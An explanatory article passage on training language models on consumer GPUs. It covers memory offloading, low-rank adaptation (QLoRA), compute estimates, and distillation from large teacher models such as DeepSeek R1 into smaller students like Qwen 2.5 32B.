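Programs can work around this limit by keeping some of these numbers in main memory until the card needs them. In *ZeRO-Offload* (2021), Ren and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model on a single GPU this way. *MegaTrain* (2026), by Yuan and colleagues, is about full-precision training of models with more than 100 billion parameters, also on one GPU.

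At 16 bytes per parameter, a model with 100 billion parameters needs 1.6 terabytes of memory, which large servers have but home computers don't. That much memory would solve the storage problem but not the shortage of compute. Training such a model from scratch at Chinchilla's ratio takes about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, or 190 years on an RTX 5090. Adapting an already trained model with 10 million tokens of, say, legal documents takes only about 6 × 10^18 FLOP, or a little over eight hours on the same card at full speed.

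There is a way to adapt models that needs much less memory. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by a table *W* of 5,120 by 5,120 numbers. Low-rank adaptation leaves *W* unchanged and adds the product of two thin tables:

$W' = W + BA$

If *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, together they contain about 160,000 numbers, while *W* has 26 million. Only those 160,000 need the extra memory for training, and *W* can stay in its 4-bit form. In *QLoRA* (2023), Dettmers and colleagues used this method to turn a 33-billion-parameter language model into a capable chatbot in under 12 hours on one consumer card. *B* and *A* can make only fairly simple changes to what the layer does, so the method needs a model that already has most of the necessary knowledge.

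One to eight gaming cards were enough to train models from scratch on narrow tasks where a program can generate all the training data, such as Jones's Hex games and TabPFN's synthetic tables. Training a model to answer questions about history or medicine takes a vast amount of text.

### Small models that learn from large ones

The high-scoring models that run on one card took far more than one card to train. Qwen 2.5 32B, for example, was trained on about 18 trillion tokens. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, that is about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which would take an RTX 5090 about 550 years. Developers deliberately train small models on much more data than Chinchilla's ratio recommends, about 20 times as much per parameter for recent open models, according to a 2025 finding summarised in Epoch's list. This doesn't produce the best model for a given training budget, but it produces a better model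 of a size that people can run cheaply.

Many small models also learn from larger ones through distillation. In its original form, the large model, called the teacher, gives a probability for every possible next token, and the small model, the student, adjusts its own probabilities to match. If $p_T(y)$ and $p_S(y)$ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for token *y*, the student's penalty is

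$-\sum_{y} p_T(y)\,\ln p_S(y)$

which is lowest when the two agree. Suppose a text continues "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra". Ordinary training rewards the student only for the probability it gives to that one word. A teacher might give 95% to "Canberra", 2% to "the", 1% to "a" and almost nothing to "purple", so the student learns from a single example which other continuations are plausible.

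A simpler form of distillation needs only the text that the teacher model generates. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used its large reasoning model R1 to produce about 800,000 examples, mostly worked solutions, and trained smaller models on them. In Epoch's data, one of these smaller models, Qwen 2.5 32B, scored 47% on GPQA Diamond before this training and 62% after.

DeepSeek's 2025 report on R1 also describes training a Qwen model of the same size without a teacher. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries problems and gets a reward for correct answers. After more than 10,000 steps, this model solved 47% of the problems from a difficult mathematics competition, while the model distilled from R1 solved 73%. Learning from R1 therefore worked better and took much less compute, at least compared with that amount of reinforcement learning.

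Some training runs have needed even less compute. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 32B on 1,000 questions with reasoning written by one of Google's Gemini models. This took 26 minutes on 16 H100 data-centre cards, or about seven card-hours. In Epoch's data, the trained model scored 60% on GPQA Diamond. A later version, trained on R1's reasoning, scored 64%.

The seven card-hours exclude most of the compute behind that ability. The student started from a model that had taken 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and Epoch estimates that training the teacher, R1, took another 4 × 10^24. Any number of students can learn from the same teacher, so each one's share of the teacher's compute may be tiny. But a card owner who benefits from this training couldn't have done it themselves, because the two runs would have taken more than a thousand years on one RTX 5090.
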